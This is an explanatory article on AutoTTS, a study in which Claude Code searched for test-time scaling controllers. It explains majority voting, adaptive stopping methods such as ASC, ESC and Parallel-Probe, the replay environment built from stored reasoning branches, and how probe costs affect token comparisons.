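# AutoTTS: how Claude Code found a test-time scaling algorithm, and how it compares with human-designed ones

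## Test-time scaling and what the experiment set out to automate

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a language model answers a question, to improve the answer without retraining the model. The simplest version has the model answer the same question many times and takes the most common answer. More efficient versions follow rules about when to try again, keep going or stop, and researchers have mostly written those rules by hand.

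In the May 2026 preprint *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues gave that job to a coding agent. They call their framework AutoTTS. The thirteen authors work mainly at the University of Maryland, the University of Virginia, Washington University in St. Louis, the University of North Carolina, Google and Meta. Their agent was Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which a language model reads and edits the files of a software project and runs the code.

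On competition mathematics problems not used in the search, Claude Code's program averaged 45.3% accuracy across four models at a moderate compute setting. Majority voting over 64 answers averaged 45.2%, and the program used about 70% fewer tokens. Majority voting over 64 answers uses the most tokens of the human-designed methods in the comparison, but at a higher compute setting the program was also more accurate than all of those methods in five of eight pairings of model and benchmark.

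### Tokens, chains of reasoning and votes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the number of tokens is a convenient measure of how much computation an answer takes.

Models that do well at mathematics write out their working at length before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs this kind of intermediate trace, and warns against taking "reasoning" as a claim about human-like thought. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a program can check. In the recipe the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for its R1 model, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the working, but the working still gets long.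 When Zheng and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer each problem of a 2025 mathematics competition 64 times, it wrote about 1.05 million tokens per problem, or some 16,500 per attempt.

A model that follows a single chain of reasoning has limited means of recovering from an early error, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. Using several chains is safer because the model draws each token at random from a weighted list of continuations, so a second attempt at the same question takes a different route. The final answer can then be chosen by a vote across the attempts.

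Suppose a model gets a certain question right 40% of the time, and no two of its wrong answers agree. If it answers the question ten times and the most common answer is chosen, the result is right about 95% of the time, because the right answer only has to appear twice to win.

Voting helps here only because the wrong answers are scattered. If every failed attempt instead lands on the *same* wrong answer, that answer gets 60% of the votes on average. The right one then wins about 27% of the time with ten votes (counting a tie as half a win) and about 5% of the time with 64, so extra computation makes the result worse. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version for questions with three options. For any success rate between a third and a half, adding votes drives accuracy toward 100% if the errors split evenly between the two wrong options, and toward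 zero if they all fall on one. The two cases diverge slowly. At a success rate of 40%, three votes give 42.4% accuracy in the first case and 35.2% in the second.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, with enough votes, the majority is right exactly when the right answer is the single most likely one. This rule explains both cases.

Even a perfect method of choosing among sampled answers would have limited accuracy. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a test of three models on 150 questions, with 16 answers each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, while the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. In 57% of the failed votes, then, none of the answers was right, so choosing differently among them could not have helped. A method can beat plain voting on accuracy by weighing the answers better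 or by changing which lines of reasoning get finished. Using less compute than plain voting looks easier, because when the first ten chains all agree, the next 54 rarely change the result.

### Width, depth and the controller

Zheng and colleagues describe these choices in terms of *width* and *depth*. A *branch* is one independent line of reasoning on a question, width is the number of branches opened, and depth is how far each one extends. In their experiment, a branch grows in fixed blocks of 500 tokens, which they call intervals, so a branch of 16,500 tokens is about 33 intervals deep. A vote over 64 complete answers fills a grid 64 branches wide and, on average, 33 intervals deep, and every method that uses fewer tokens leaves part of that grid empty.

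A *controller* is the program that picks which part. It has five actions:

- **Branch:** start a new line of reasoning and run it through its first interval.
- **Continue:** extend one chosen branch by one more interval.
- **Probe:** read the answer that a branch would give if it stopped at its current point. This does not extend the branch.
- **Prune:** drop a branch from further work. Its earlier answers stay on record, and the tokens already spent on it still count.
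- **Answer:** stop, and combine what the branches have produced into one final answer.

The controller also decides how to combine the branches' answers, for example by a plain majority vote or a vote that gives some branches more weight. At every step it has access to the question, the depth of each branch, which branches are still active, and the probe answers it has requested. It does not have access to the correct answer or to probes it has not taken. Its score rises with accuracy and falls with the number of intervals generated.

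Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to stop. On their project page, Zheng and colleagues replay a geometry problem from a 2025 competition. A right triangle *ABC* has *BC* = 38, and points *K* and *L* satisfy *AK* = *AL* = *BK* = *CL* = *KL* = 14. The area of *BKLC* is *n*√3, and the task is to find *n*. The answer is 104, but 196 appears early in the working. The agent's first controller stops too soon and returns 196, while its later versions continue until the branches agree on 104. However, a controller that continues past early agreement also uses extra tokens on every question where that agreement was correct, and a single problem isn't enough to determine the right balance.

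### Designing the environment instead of the strategy

Most earlier methods fit on the same grid. Some adjust the number of branches and run each one to the end. Some run a single branch and decide when to stop it, and others start with many branches and drop some along the way. Zheng and colleagues treat each method as a path through the grid that a researcher chose by hand, with thresholds tuned by intuition. On this view, finding a better method is a search that a machine can carry out.

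The paper's central idea is therefore that people should design the environment and let an agent design the strategy. The researchers decide what a controller can observe, which actions it can take, what feedback the agent gets and what counts as success. The agent then writes controllers as ordinary code, looks at how they performed, and revises them.

This works only if feedback is cheap and people have defined the search space well. Testing one controller live could mean generating up to a million tokens per question, and again for the next draft. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by storing the model's output in advance, and the whole search cost about $40. But the agent can use only the five actions it is given, so it cannot discover a method that needs a different one. They acknowledge that many existing methods fall outside their space, including tree search, in which a line of reasoning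 splits partway through, and methods that use a separate verifier to guide revisions. The experiment therefore tests a broad thesis in one fairly small space that researchers had already explored by hand. This makes it a good comparison of the agent with people, but weaker evidence about problems where nobody yet knows what the right actions are.

The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* reported that Zheng and colleagues considered the program's combination of rules nearly impossible to design by hand. They made the weaker claim that it would be "difficult" to arrive at through manual intuition alone.

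### The problems and the models

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, also for high-school students, and the models in this experiment scored lower on it. The agent developed its controllers on the 2024 AIME, and the authors kept the 2025 AIME and HMMT sets for the test. Those two sets have 30 problems each, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

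GPQA-Diamond provided one test outside mathematics. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for skilled people from other fields using a search engine.

All of these have short answers that a program can compare, which makes voting simple. But they differ in how many wrong answers are possible, with 999 for an AIME problem and three for a GPQA-Diamond question. By Liu's analysis, when errors spread evenly, the right answer wins a large vote if its share exceeds one divided by the number of options, which is 25% with four options and 0.1% with a thousand. Real errors cluster, as the 196 in the geometry problem suggests, so voting is unlikely to work when the right answer's share is anywhere near 0.1%.

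The main experiment used four small models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, voting over 64 answers scored 28.9% with the smallest model and 76.7% with the largest, so a better controller had some room to improve accuracy as well as reduce computation. A separate check used an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, a version of Meta's Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

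### Test-time scaling in late 2026

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's AIME accuracy rose with the computation spent on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces the chart. Raschka says reasoning models have since become a standard part of new releases. His example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family from July 2026, which came in three sizes with five or six effort settings each. Users of such models can increase test-time computation by changing a setting.

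Gains at the frontier have come mainly from reasoning models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also thinks test-time scaling has "likely" sped up general progress, chiefly through the long chains of reasoning that models learn to produce in training.

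It is less clear how much of this comes from the extra computation itself. A newer model may spend more tokens simply because it takes on larger tasks, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* leaves open how much of recent progress is due to computation at answer time.

Tillman separates methods that a model learns in training from those applied from outside, such as voting, and counts many of the most effective methods among the learned ones. AutoTTS is applied from outside. The Qwen3 models keep their weights and still produce the long chains they learned in training, while the controller sets how many chains to run and how long each may continue. Its savings therefore add to whatever the model gained in training. Zheng and colleagues did not try their controller on a frontier model. Doing so would take more than a larger budget,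 because a probe requires stopping a chain partway and reading off an answer. That is possible with an open model run on one's own machines, but generally not through a commercial service that hides the model's reasoning.

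## The human-designed methods to beat

Zheng and colleagues compared Claude Code's program with four methods that researchers published between 2022 and early 2026. All four pick the final answer by a majority vote in which every branch counts equally. They differ in how many branches they open, whether they run each branch to its end, and how much agreement they require before stopping.

### Self-consistency

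*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic vote. At the time, models usually produced a single solution by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much smaller model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

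"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" argues that voting should help because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The paper also tests weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. With weighted votes, PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because it assigned almost the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

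Self-consistency has no stopping rule. The user picks a number of branches and the model completes all of them. The AutoTTS comparison uses SC@64, which runs 64 branches.

### Adaptive-Consistency

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency (ASC), which generates answers one at a time and, after each one, estimates the probability that the most common answer so far will stay ahead.

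Let *v*₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. ASC ignores all other answers. Let θ be the leader's true share of the votes that go to these two, meaning the share it would have after unlimited sampling. Before any votes come in, ASC treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to

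θ^(*v*₁) × (1 − θ)^(*v*₂).

By Bayes' rule, this expression also gives the relative plausibility of each θ given the votes. Scaled to total 1, it is the Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution. ASC's confidence is the share of that distribution above θ = 0.5. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains that this is the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling continued forever.

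When the runner-up has no votes, the confidence is 1 − (1/2)^(*v*₁ + 1). Three unanimous answers give 1 − 1/16, or 0.938, and four give 1 − 1/32, or 0.969. The standard threshold is 0.95, so ASC stops after four unanimous answers. At 4–1 the confidence is only 0.891, and ASC continues until at least 6–1 (0.965). If the runner-up gets a second vote before then, the leader needs eight (0.967). Errors delay stopping less when they are scattered. If three different wrong answers get one vote each, the runner-up still has only one, so six votes for the leader are enough.

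ASC therefore uses very little compute on problems that are easy for the model, completing four branches instead of the 64 that SC@64 completes. It saves less with weaker models, because their answers agree less. With a cap of 40 answers, Aggarwal and colleagues found that ASC needed an average of 10.0 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.7 with the weaker Vicuna-13B. Across 17 datasets and three models, ASC used 3.3 times fewer samples than self-consistency and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

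The confidence is only about which answer will win the vote. If the model's most common answer is wrong, ASC gets to that wrong answer sooner. The 95% figure is also based on the assumption that lopsided questions are as common as close ones. When the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the first four samples agree one time in eight, and ASC then stops even though the two answers are tied.

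Two later papers refine the statistics, though neither is in the AutoTTS comparison. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) replaces the flat starting assumption with one based on the model's previous answers to similar problems, and reaches similar accuracy with fewer samples. *CITE* (2026) develops a rule that limits the chance of certifying the wrong leader, even though it checks the votes repeatedly.

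ASC's main practical drawback is that it can be slow. Each branch has to finish before the next one starts, so a hard question can take many times longer than with self-consistency, which can run all its branches at once.

### Early-stopping self-consistency

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, estimated that voting over 64 answers to every problem in MATH, a large benchmark of competition problems, would cost about $2,000 with the GPT-4 service available at the time. Their alternative, early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), generates answers in small batches and stops as soon as all the answers in a batch are the same. If no batch is unanimous, it takes a vote over all the answers generated. On MATH they used batches of eight and a cap of 64 answers, and the AutoTTS comparison uses the same values.

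If all eight samples in a batch give the same answer, that is strong evidence that the answer would win the full vote. An answer that isn't the model's most likely one has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that all eight samples in a given batch give it is at most (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%. Li and colleagues give a limit of 0.2%, based on a normal approximation.

However, unanimity is a strict requirement. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, 43% of batches are unanimous. The figure falls to 17% at 80% and below 2% at 60%. In the 60% case, ESC generates all 64 answers in almost nine runs out of ten. The results on MATH follow this pattern. ESC generated an average of 42.4 answers out of 64 with GPT-4 and 62.5 with Llama-2 7B, which got fewer than 8% of the problems right. In both cases, accuracy was almost the same as with self-consistency.

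The eight branches in a batch can run in parallel, so ESC needs at most eight rounds, while ASC may need 64. *BARS* (2026) describes a variant that moves the window of eight forward one answer at a time. This variant can detect a unanimous run that spans two batches, but it is less parallel.

### Parallel-Probe

ASC and ESC save tokens by opening fewer branches, but they run each one to its end. The controller in *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) instead starts 64 branches together and probes them all every 500 tokens. To probe a branch, it inserts a marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next.

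The controller does nothing with these answers during a warm-up of *W* probes. After that, it drops any branch that has disagreed with the current majority for *k* probes in a row. It stops all the branches when the majority answer has stayed the same for *u* probes in a row, and returns that answer. If this never happens, it takes a vote among the remaining branches.

In their sensitivity tests, Zheng, Huang and colleagues used warm-ups of 12 or 15 probes and pruned after 8, 10 or 12 disagreements. During a 12-probe warm-up, each branch can generate up to 6,000 tokens, or 384,000 across 64 branches. ASC uses only 66,000 tokens on an easy problem, from four branches of 16,500 tokens each.

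The design came from an analysis of 128 branches on each of 90 competition problems, for each of four Qwen3 models. On average, the majority answer reached its final value at 31% of the length of the longest branch, so most of the later tokens made no difference to the vote. But that point can only be identified in hindsight, because while the branches are still running, a settled majority looks the same as one that is about to change.

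The paper's main results are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT. ASC and ESC came within 0.1 points of SC@64's accuracy on every model, so the table only gives their savings.

| Model | SC@64 accuracy | Parallel-Probe accuracy | Tokens saved by ASC | Tokens saved by ESC | Tokens saved by Parallel-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.8% | 23.3% | 28.1% | 2.0% | 22.2% |
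| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 11.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8% | 66.8% | 67.3% | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 68.5% | 63.7% | 29.9% | 25.1% |

ASC saved the most tokens on every model. Parallel-Probe's advantage was speed, which the paper measures by the number of tokens the model must generate one after another. Compared with SC@64, Parallel-Probe cut this number by 31% to 36%, while ESC multiplied it by four to six and ASC by 11 to 22. The AutoTTS comparison counts only total tokens, so Parallel-Probe's speed doesn't affect its result there, and ASC is the hardest of the four methods to beat.

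Zheng, Huang and colleagues also removed parts of Parallel-Probe one at a time, using the smallest model on the two AIME sets. Without the warm-up, accuracy fell from 25.8% to 23.5%, although token use fell by 19%. Turning off pruning increased token use by 14.7%, and turning off early stopping increased it by up to 8.6%. They then tested a simpler rule that ends each branch when its answer stops changing, regardless of the other branches. Its accuracy was 22.4%, and it used 11.4% more tokens than Parallel-Probe.

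Parallel-Probe did much worse in a later test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, ran it on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it scored 35% on HMMT, against 70% for the full vote. Across their tests, it lost 9 to 35 points of accuracy when it saved a substantial number of tokens. When they tuned it to preserve accuracy, it saved at most 4% of tokens. They were proposing a competing method, and they used 512 branches, different models and a probe only every 2,048 tokens. Their results therefore show that the savings depend heavily on the setup, but don't overturn the original figures.

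They also show how the method fails. On one HMMT problem, 89% of the branches initially gave the same wrong answer, which stayed in the lead until about halfway through. A rule that waits for a stable majority stops too early on such a problem. Waiting for a few more probes may not help much, because successive probes are not independent. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about single chains. Each probe uses a longer version of the same text, so repeated agreement shows only that the answer hasn't changed yet. Parallel-Probe's 64 branches are independent of one another, but eight successive probes of those branches are far from independent.

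Tong Zheng is the first author of both the Parallel-Probe and AutoTTS papers, and five other people also worked on both. AutoTTS reuses Parallel-Probe's data protocol, with 128 stored branches per problem, a probe every 500 tokens and results averaged over 64 simulated runs. The baseline results are also identical in the two papers, except for ASC on Qwen3-4B, where AutoTTS lists fewer tokens. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it lists 277,000 tokens per problem, compared with 325,000 in the earlier paper.

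### The four methods on one question

An invented example shows where each method spends its tokens. Suppose that the answer to a counting problem is 72, and that a model's 64 branches fall into three groups:

- Forty branches overlook a case and at first give 54. After 10,000 tokens they find the case and switch to 72, and they finish at 16,000 tokens.
- Sixteen branches never find the missing case and finish with 54 at 12,000 tokens.
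- Eight branches wander for 32,000 tokens, and their wrong answers match no other branch.

SC@64 runs all 64 branches to completion, generating 1,088,000 tokens, and returns 72 by 40 votes to 16. The eight wandering branches use nearly a quarter of the tokens, and each gives a different wrong answer.

For ASC, the order of the branches matters. Suppose the answers come in as 72, 54, 72, 72, a stray answer, 72, 54, and then 72 four times. 72 now leads 54 by 8 to 2, so ASC stops, after 11 branches and 184,000 tokens. It returns the right answer with about a sixth of the tokens SC@64 uses. But the 11 branches run one after another, so the run takes nearly six times as long as 64 branches in parallel. ASC would have wrongly returned 54 if the first four branches had all ended in 54, which happens about once in 256 runs.

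If each of ESC's batches of eight contains one wandering branch, no batch is unanimous, so ESC generates the same 1,088,000 tokens as SC@64. It also takes eight times as long, because each batch has to wait for its slowest branch.

In this example, Parallel-Probe has a warm-up of 12 probes, and *k* and *u* are both eight. When the warm-up ends at 6,000 tokens per branch, 56 of the 64 branches give 54, as they have from the start, so the controller stops and returns 54. That answer is wrong, and the branches have used 384,000 tokens in total. The majority would have changed after another 4,000 tokens per branch.

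The result depends on when the branches correct themselves. If the forty branches find the missing case by 4,000 tokens, 72 takes the lead at the eighth probe. The controller drops the eight wandering branches at the end of the warm-up and stops at the 15th probe with the right answer. The other three methods use only final answers, so the timing doesn't affect them.

| Method | Total tokens | Tokens generated one after another | Answer |
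|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 1,088,000 | 32,000 | 72 (right) |
| ASC | 184,000 | 184,000 | 72 (right) |
| ESC | 1,088,000 | 256,000 | 72 (right) |
| Parallel-Probe, late correction | 384,000 | 6,000 | 54 (wrong) |
| Parallel-Probe, early correction | 468,000 | 7,500 | 72 (right) |

ASC opens few branches but completes each one, even if its reasoning goes off track. Parallel-Probe can stop branches early, but it always starts with 64. None of the four methods starts with a few branches, adds more only when they disagree, and stops them partway when they agree, so a new controller could try that combination.

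### Methods missing from the comparison

The most notable omission is DeepConf. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it nine months before AutoTTS was published. DeepConf measures the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Confidence is high when nearly all the probability is on one token and low when it is spread over several. DeepConf first completes 16 branches and finds the lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token stretch of each. It uses these values to set a threshold, then ends any later branch whose confidence falls below it. The remaining branches vote on the answer, weighted by their confidence, and generation stops once one answer has a large enough share of the vote.

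Fu and colleagues report that DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a 512-way vote, with equal or higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that it could also lower accuracy. In their HMMT tests, one version raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 70.0% to 78.7% but lowered Qwen3-next's from 86.9% to 82.2%.

Zheng and colleagues cite DeepConf but don't test it. It needs token probabilities, which their controllers cannot read. They compare only methods that work from answers alone, so their results don't show whether the discovered program would beat a good method that uses more information. One such method is STOP, from *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026), which came out a month before AutoTTS. STOP learns to recognise unpromising branches from the model's internal representations and reportedly saves more than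 70% of tokens.

Several other methods appeared after AutoTTS. One of them, MARS (Chen and colleagues, June 2026), addresses the false consensus directly. It estimates how likely each unfinished branch is to change its answer, from features such as how often it has changed before. It stops only if the leading answer would still lead after the expected changes went against it. A lead of 300 votes to 150 is safe if 20 branches are still running, but not if 400 are likely to change. MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than self-consistency, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. ASC cut token use by more on the larger Qwen3 models, but MARS keeps its branches running in parallel.

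Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, track how firmly each branch has settled on an answer over its last few probes. Their controller drops undecided branches, stops settled ones but keeps their votes, and uses the freed computation to copy a promising branch partway through and continue it in a new direction. It used 18% to 30% fewer tokens than self-consistency and was 22% to 32% faster. They also found that token-level uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether a branch's answer would stay the same over the next five probes (at most 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the model's confidence in the probed answer). This is compatible with DeepConf, which uses token confidence to find branches that are likely to be wrong, and suggests that the two signals are useful for different decisions.

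*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) also copies branches partway through, starting from one shared opening of 2,048 tokens. A version with early stopping used substantially fewer tokens than DeepConf, with about the same or slightly lower accuracy. Like tree search, both forking methods need an action that the AutoTTS agent didn't have.

*ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with a language model that reads the solutions so far, decides whether to request another independent attempt, and writes the final answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, it scored 85.9% with an average of 2.14 attempts per question, while a single attempt and a majority vote both scored 83.3%. ATLAS needs only finished solutions, so unlike Parallel-Probe it works with commercial models that cannot be stopped and probed partway. But the managing model also uses tokens, and a fair comparison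 with a method that is only a few lines of code would have to count them.

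## Building an environment where controllers can be tested cheaply

Testing each new controller on live models would have made the search slow and expensive. Running SC@64 once on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME takes about 115 million tokens across the four Qwen3 models, and a single run is a noisy measurement. Zheng and colleagues instead tested controllers on stored model output, which works only because they restricted what a controller can do.

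### The formal problem

At any point in a run, the *state* has six parts:

- *q*, the question.
- *m*, the number of branches opened so far.
- *I*, the set of branches that are still active.
- ℓ, the depth of every branch in intervals, including branches the controller has dropped.
- *Z*, the text of each branch up to each interval boundary. These partial texts are called prefixes.
- Ω, the probe answers revealed so far, each with its branch and depth.

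A run starts with no branches. Each of the five actions then changes the state in a fixed way.

| Action | Effect on the state | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| BRANCH | Adds a new active branch at depth 1 | 1 |
| CONTINUE(*i*) | Extends branch *i* by one interval | 1 |
| PROBE(*i*) | Adds branch *i*'s answer at its current depth to Ω | κ |
| PRUNE(*i*) | Removes branch *i* from the active set | 0 |
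| ANSWER | Ends the run and combines the answers | 0 |

A controller can apply CONTINUE, PROBE and PRUNE only to active branches, and it can't undo any action, including pruning. PROBE reads the answer only at a branch's current depth, so a controller that extends a branch without probing it first can't go back for the answer at the earlier depth.

The cost of a run is the sum of all the depths plus a charge κ for each probe:

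Cost = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ + κ × (number of probes).

Formally, a controller is a rule that takes the state and a number β and gives a probability for each permitted action. β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how freely the controller spends. (It has nothing to do with the Beta distribution that ASC uses.) Each controller also has its own rule for combining answers at the end. The aim is to maximise the average, over questions and random draws, of

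(1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − γ × Cost.

Here γ is the accuracy deducted for each interval used, and the ranking of two methods can depend on it. With Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, Parallel-Probe scored 81.5% using 731,000 tokens per problem, while ASC scored 80.4% using 226,000. Parallel-Probe used about 1,010 more intervals per problem to gain 1.1 points, so it is the better method only if γ is below about 0.000011.

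The experiment doesn't depend on a value of γ. Zheng and colleagues run each controller at several values of β, record accuracy and tokens separately, and choose the final controller by its accuracy on the search problems. Token use affects the search mainly through the agent's instructions, which are to aim for high accuracy first and low token use second.

### A run with three branches

The table shows an invented run in which a controller opens two branches, finds that they disagree, and opens a third to break the tie. The example counts no compute for probes (κ = 0).

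| Actions | Depths afterwards | Answers revealed | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, BRANCH | 1, 1 | | 2 |
| CONTINUE(1), CONTINUE(2) | 2, 2 | | 4 |
| PROBE(1), PROBE(2) | 2, 2 | 12, 30 | 4 |
| BRANCH, CONTINUE(3), PROBE(3) | 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 6 |
| PRUNE(2) | 2, 2, 2 | | 6 |
| CONTINUE(1), CONTINUE(3) | 3, 2, 3 | | 8 |
| PROBE(1), PROBE(3) | 3, 2, 3 | 12, 12 | 8 |
| ANSWER | 3, 2, 3 | returns 12 | 8 |

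The run uses eight intervals, or 4,000 tokens, including two intervals from the branch that the controller dropped. The controller also made five probes, so the total under the general formula is 8 + 5κ intervals. If a probe takes 30 tokens, κ is 30/500 = 0.06 and the total is 8.3 intervals.

### The replay table

The controller in this example based all its decisions on five probe answers. If the three branches and their answers were already saved in a file, a program could look up those five entries and get the same result without running the model. The file might contain the following answers, with the five that the controller read in bold.

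| Branch | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | **12** | **12** | 12 (end) | |
| 2 | 30 | **30** | 30 | 12 | 12 (end) |
| 3 | 12 | **12** | **12** | 30 | 30 (end) |

A controller that waited longer before dropping branches would have kept branch 2 and found that its answer switches to 12 at 2,000 tokens. It would also have found that branch 3 switches away from 12. The same file can be used to test both controllers and any others that use the same actions.

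AutoTTS follows the protocol that Zheng, Huang and colleagues developed for Parallel-Probe in a testbed called SCOUT. Each of the four Qwen3 models generates its 128 branches per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and at zero all the branches would be essentially the same. According to their project page, Zheng and colleagues generate the full branches first, then cut each one every 500 tokens and collect the answer the model would give at each cut.

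The resulting file can be small, because a controller needs only the list of probe answers, the final answer and the length in tokens for each branch. An average branch on the 2024 AIME is about 15,000 tokens long, which gives about 30 probe answers. This comes to about 3,800 answers per problem and model, or 460,000 for the whole search set. *From Pareto to Preference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has Tong Zheng as one of its three joint lead authors, built a later pool on the same plan. It left out the questions and the reasoning text, and tested controllers on CPUs, without GPUs.

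Each of a controller's 64 simulated runs on a problem uses a different random selection from the stored branches. Testing one setting of one controller on the search set therefore takes 7,680 runs (30 problems × 4 models × 64 selections). Doing these runs live with SC@64 would take about 7.4 billion tokens.

### Why replay is valid here

Replaying stored branches is valid only if the controller's choices don't affect the text the model generates. That condition holds here because the model generates each branch using only the question and that branch's earlier text. A controller can pause, resume or drop a branch, but it can't change the probabilities from which the next 500 tokens are sampled. Because sampling is random, a live run wouldn't reproduce the stored text word for word unless it used the same random draws, but live and replayed results should agree on average over many runs.

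Probes could break this rule, because each one adds text that prompts the model for an answer. If that text stayed in the branch, the model would read it when it continued, and its later reasoning would depend on how often the controller had probed. Zheng and colleagues cut and probe each branch only after it is complete, so the stored branches contain no such text. A live version has to keep the text out by probing a copy of the branch and discarding the copy.

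The controller must also have no access to the later entries in the file. Zheng and colleagues tell the agent not to use hidden future information or the correct answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues go further by automatically rejecting any controller whose code tries to read files, use the network or inspect the program around it.

Testing every method on the same stored branches also makes comparisons fairer, as Zheng, Huang and colleagues emphasise. In live tests, one method might do better because the model happened to write better solutions for it. With a shared pool, this luck affects all the methods alike.

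However, the 64 runs aren't independent, because they all draw from the same pool of 128 branches. Two random selections of 64 share 32 branches on average, and any chance imbalance in the pool affects every run. Suppose a model is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a question. Majority votes over newly generated branches would be right half the time. But a pool of 128 could easily contain 70 right answers and 58 wrong ones, and a vote among 64 branches from that pool is right about 86% of the time. Averaging over more selections estimates the 86% more precisely, but only new branches could bring it closer to 50%. The error is largest on questions where the vote is close. It can go in either direction, so it partly cancels out over many questions, but a benchmark of 30 problems may have only a few close ones.

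### The interface the agent actually gets

The code that Claude Code writes doesn't call the five formal actions. It uses a slightly different set of functions:

- `probe_new` opens a branch, generates its first interval and returns the current answer.
- `probe_more` extends an existing branch by one interval and returns the new answer.
- `get_new_branch_final_answer` runs a new branch to its end and returns only the final answer. It is there for methods such as ASC and ESC, which never look at unfinished branches.

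The first two functions each combine two formal actions. `probe_new` is BRANCH followed by PROBE, and `probe_more` is CONTINUE followed by PROBE. According to the agent's instructions, both calls represent "actual reasoning progress, not just answer inspection". Both also indicate whether the branch has finished. There is no function for pruning, because a controller can just stop extending a branch. The controller answers by returning a result. Another function returns the number of tokens used so far.

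Because of the merger, a controller cannot extend a branch without also reading its answer. This does no harm as long as probes don't count as compute, since the controller can ignore an answer it doesn't need. If they did count, a controller might do better by checking a branch only every few intervals, or by checking more often as the branch got longer. The formal model allows such schedules, but the agent could not write one with these two functions.

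The interface also omits the prefixes, which contain the text of each branch. In the formal model, a controller can read this text, so it could look for a case that the reasoning has missed or notice that the model is repeating itself. The actual functions return only answers, so every controller in the experiment has to judge a branch by its sequence of answers and its length. The agent therefore searched a smaller space of controllers than the formal model describes, though it still included all four human-designed methods.

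### What a probe really costs

Zheng and colleagues include a term for probes in their formula, but they don't count probes in replay, where each one is only a lookup. A live system has to generate tokens for each probe. Wang, Liu and colleagues measure these tokens in their later pool, where each probe takes about 30 tokens and there is one for every 500 tokens of reasoning. They add the probe tokens to each controller's total.

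At that rate, a controller that probes after every interval uses up to 6% more tokens than AutoTTS reports. Counting probes would reduce the main result, the discovered program's saving over SC@64, only slightly, from 69.5% to about 68%.

Counting probe tokens matters more in close comparisons with SC@64, ASC and ESC, which don't probe, so their totals wouldn't change. With Qwen3-4B on the held-out problems, the discovered program used 349,000 tokens per problem at the moderate setting, against 333,000 for ASC. Counting probes would raise the program's figure to about 370,000, which is 11% more than ASC instead of 5%. It would add the same overhead to Parallel-Probe, so the discovered program's token use relative to Parallel-Probe wouldn't change much.

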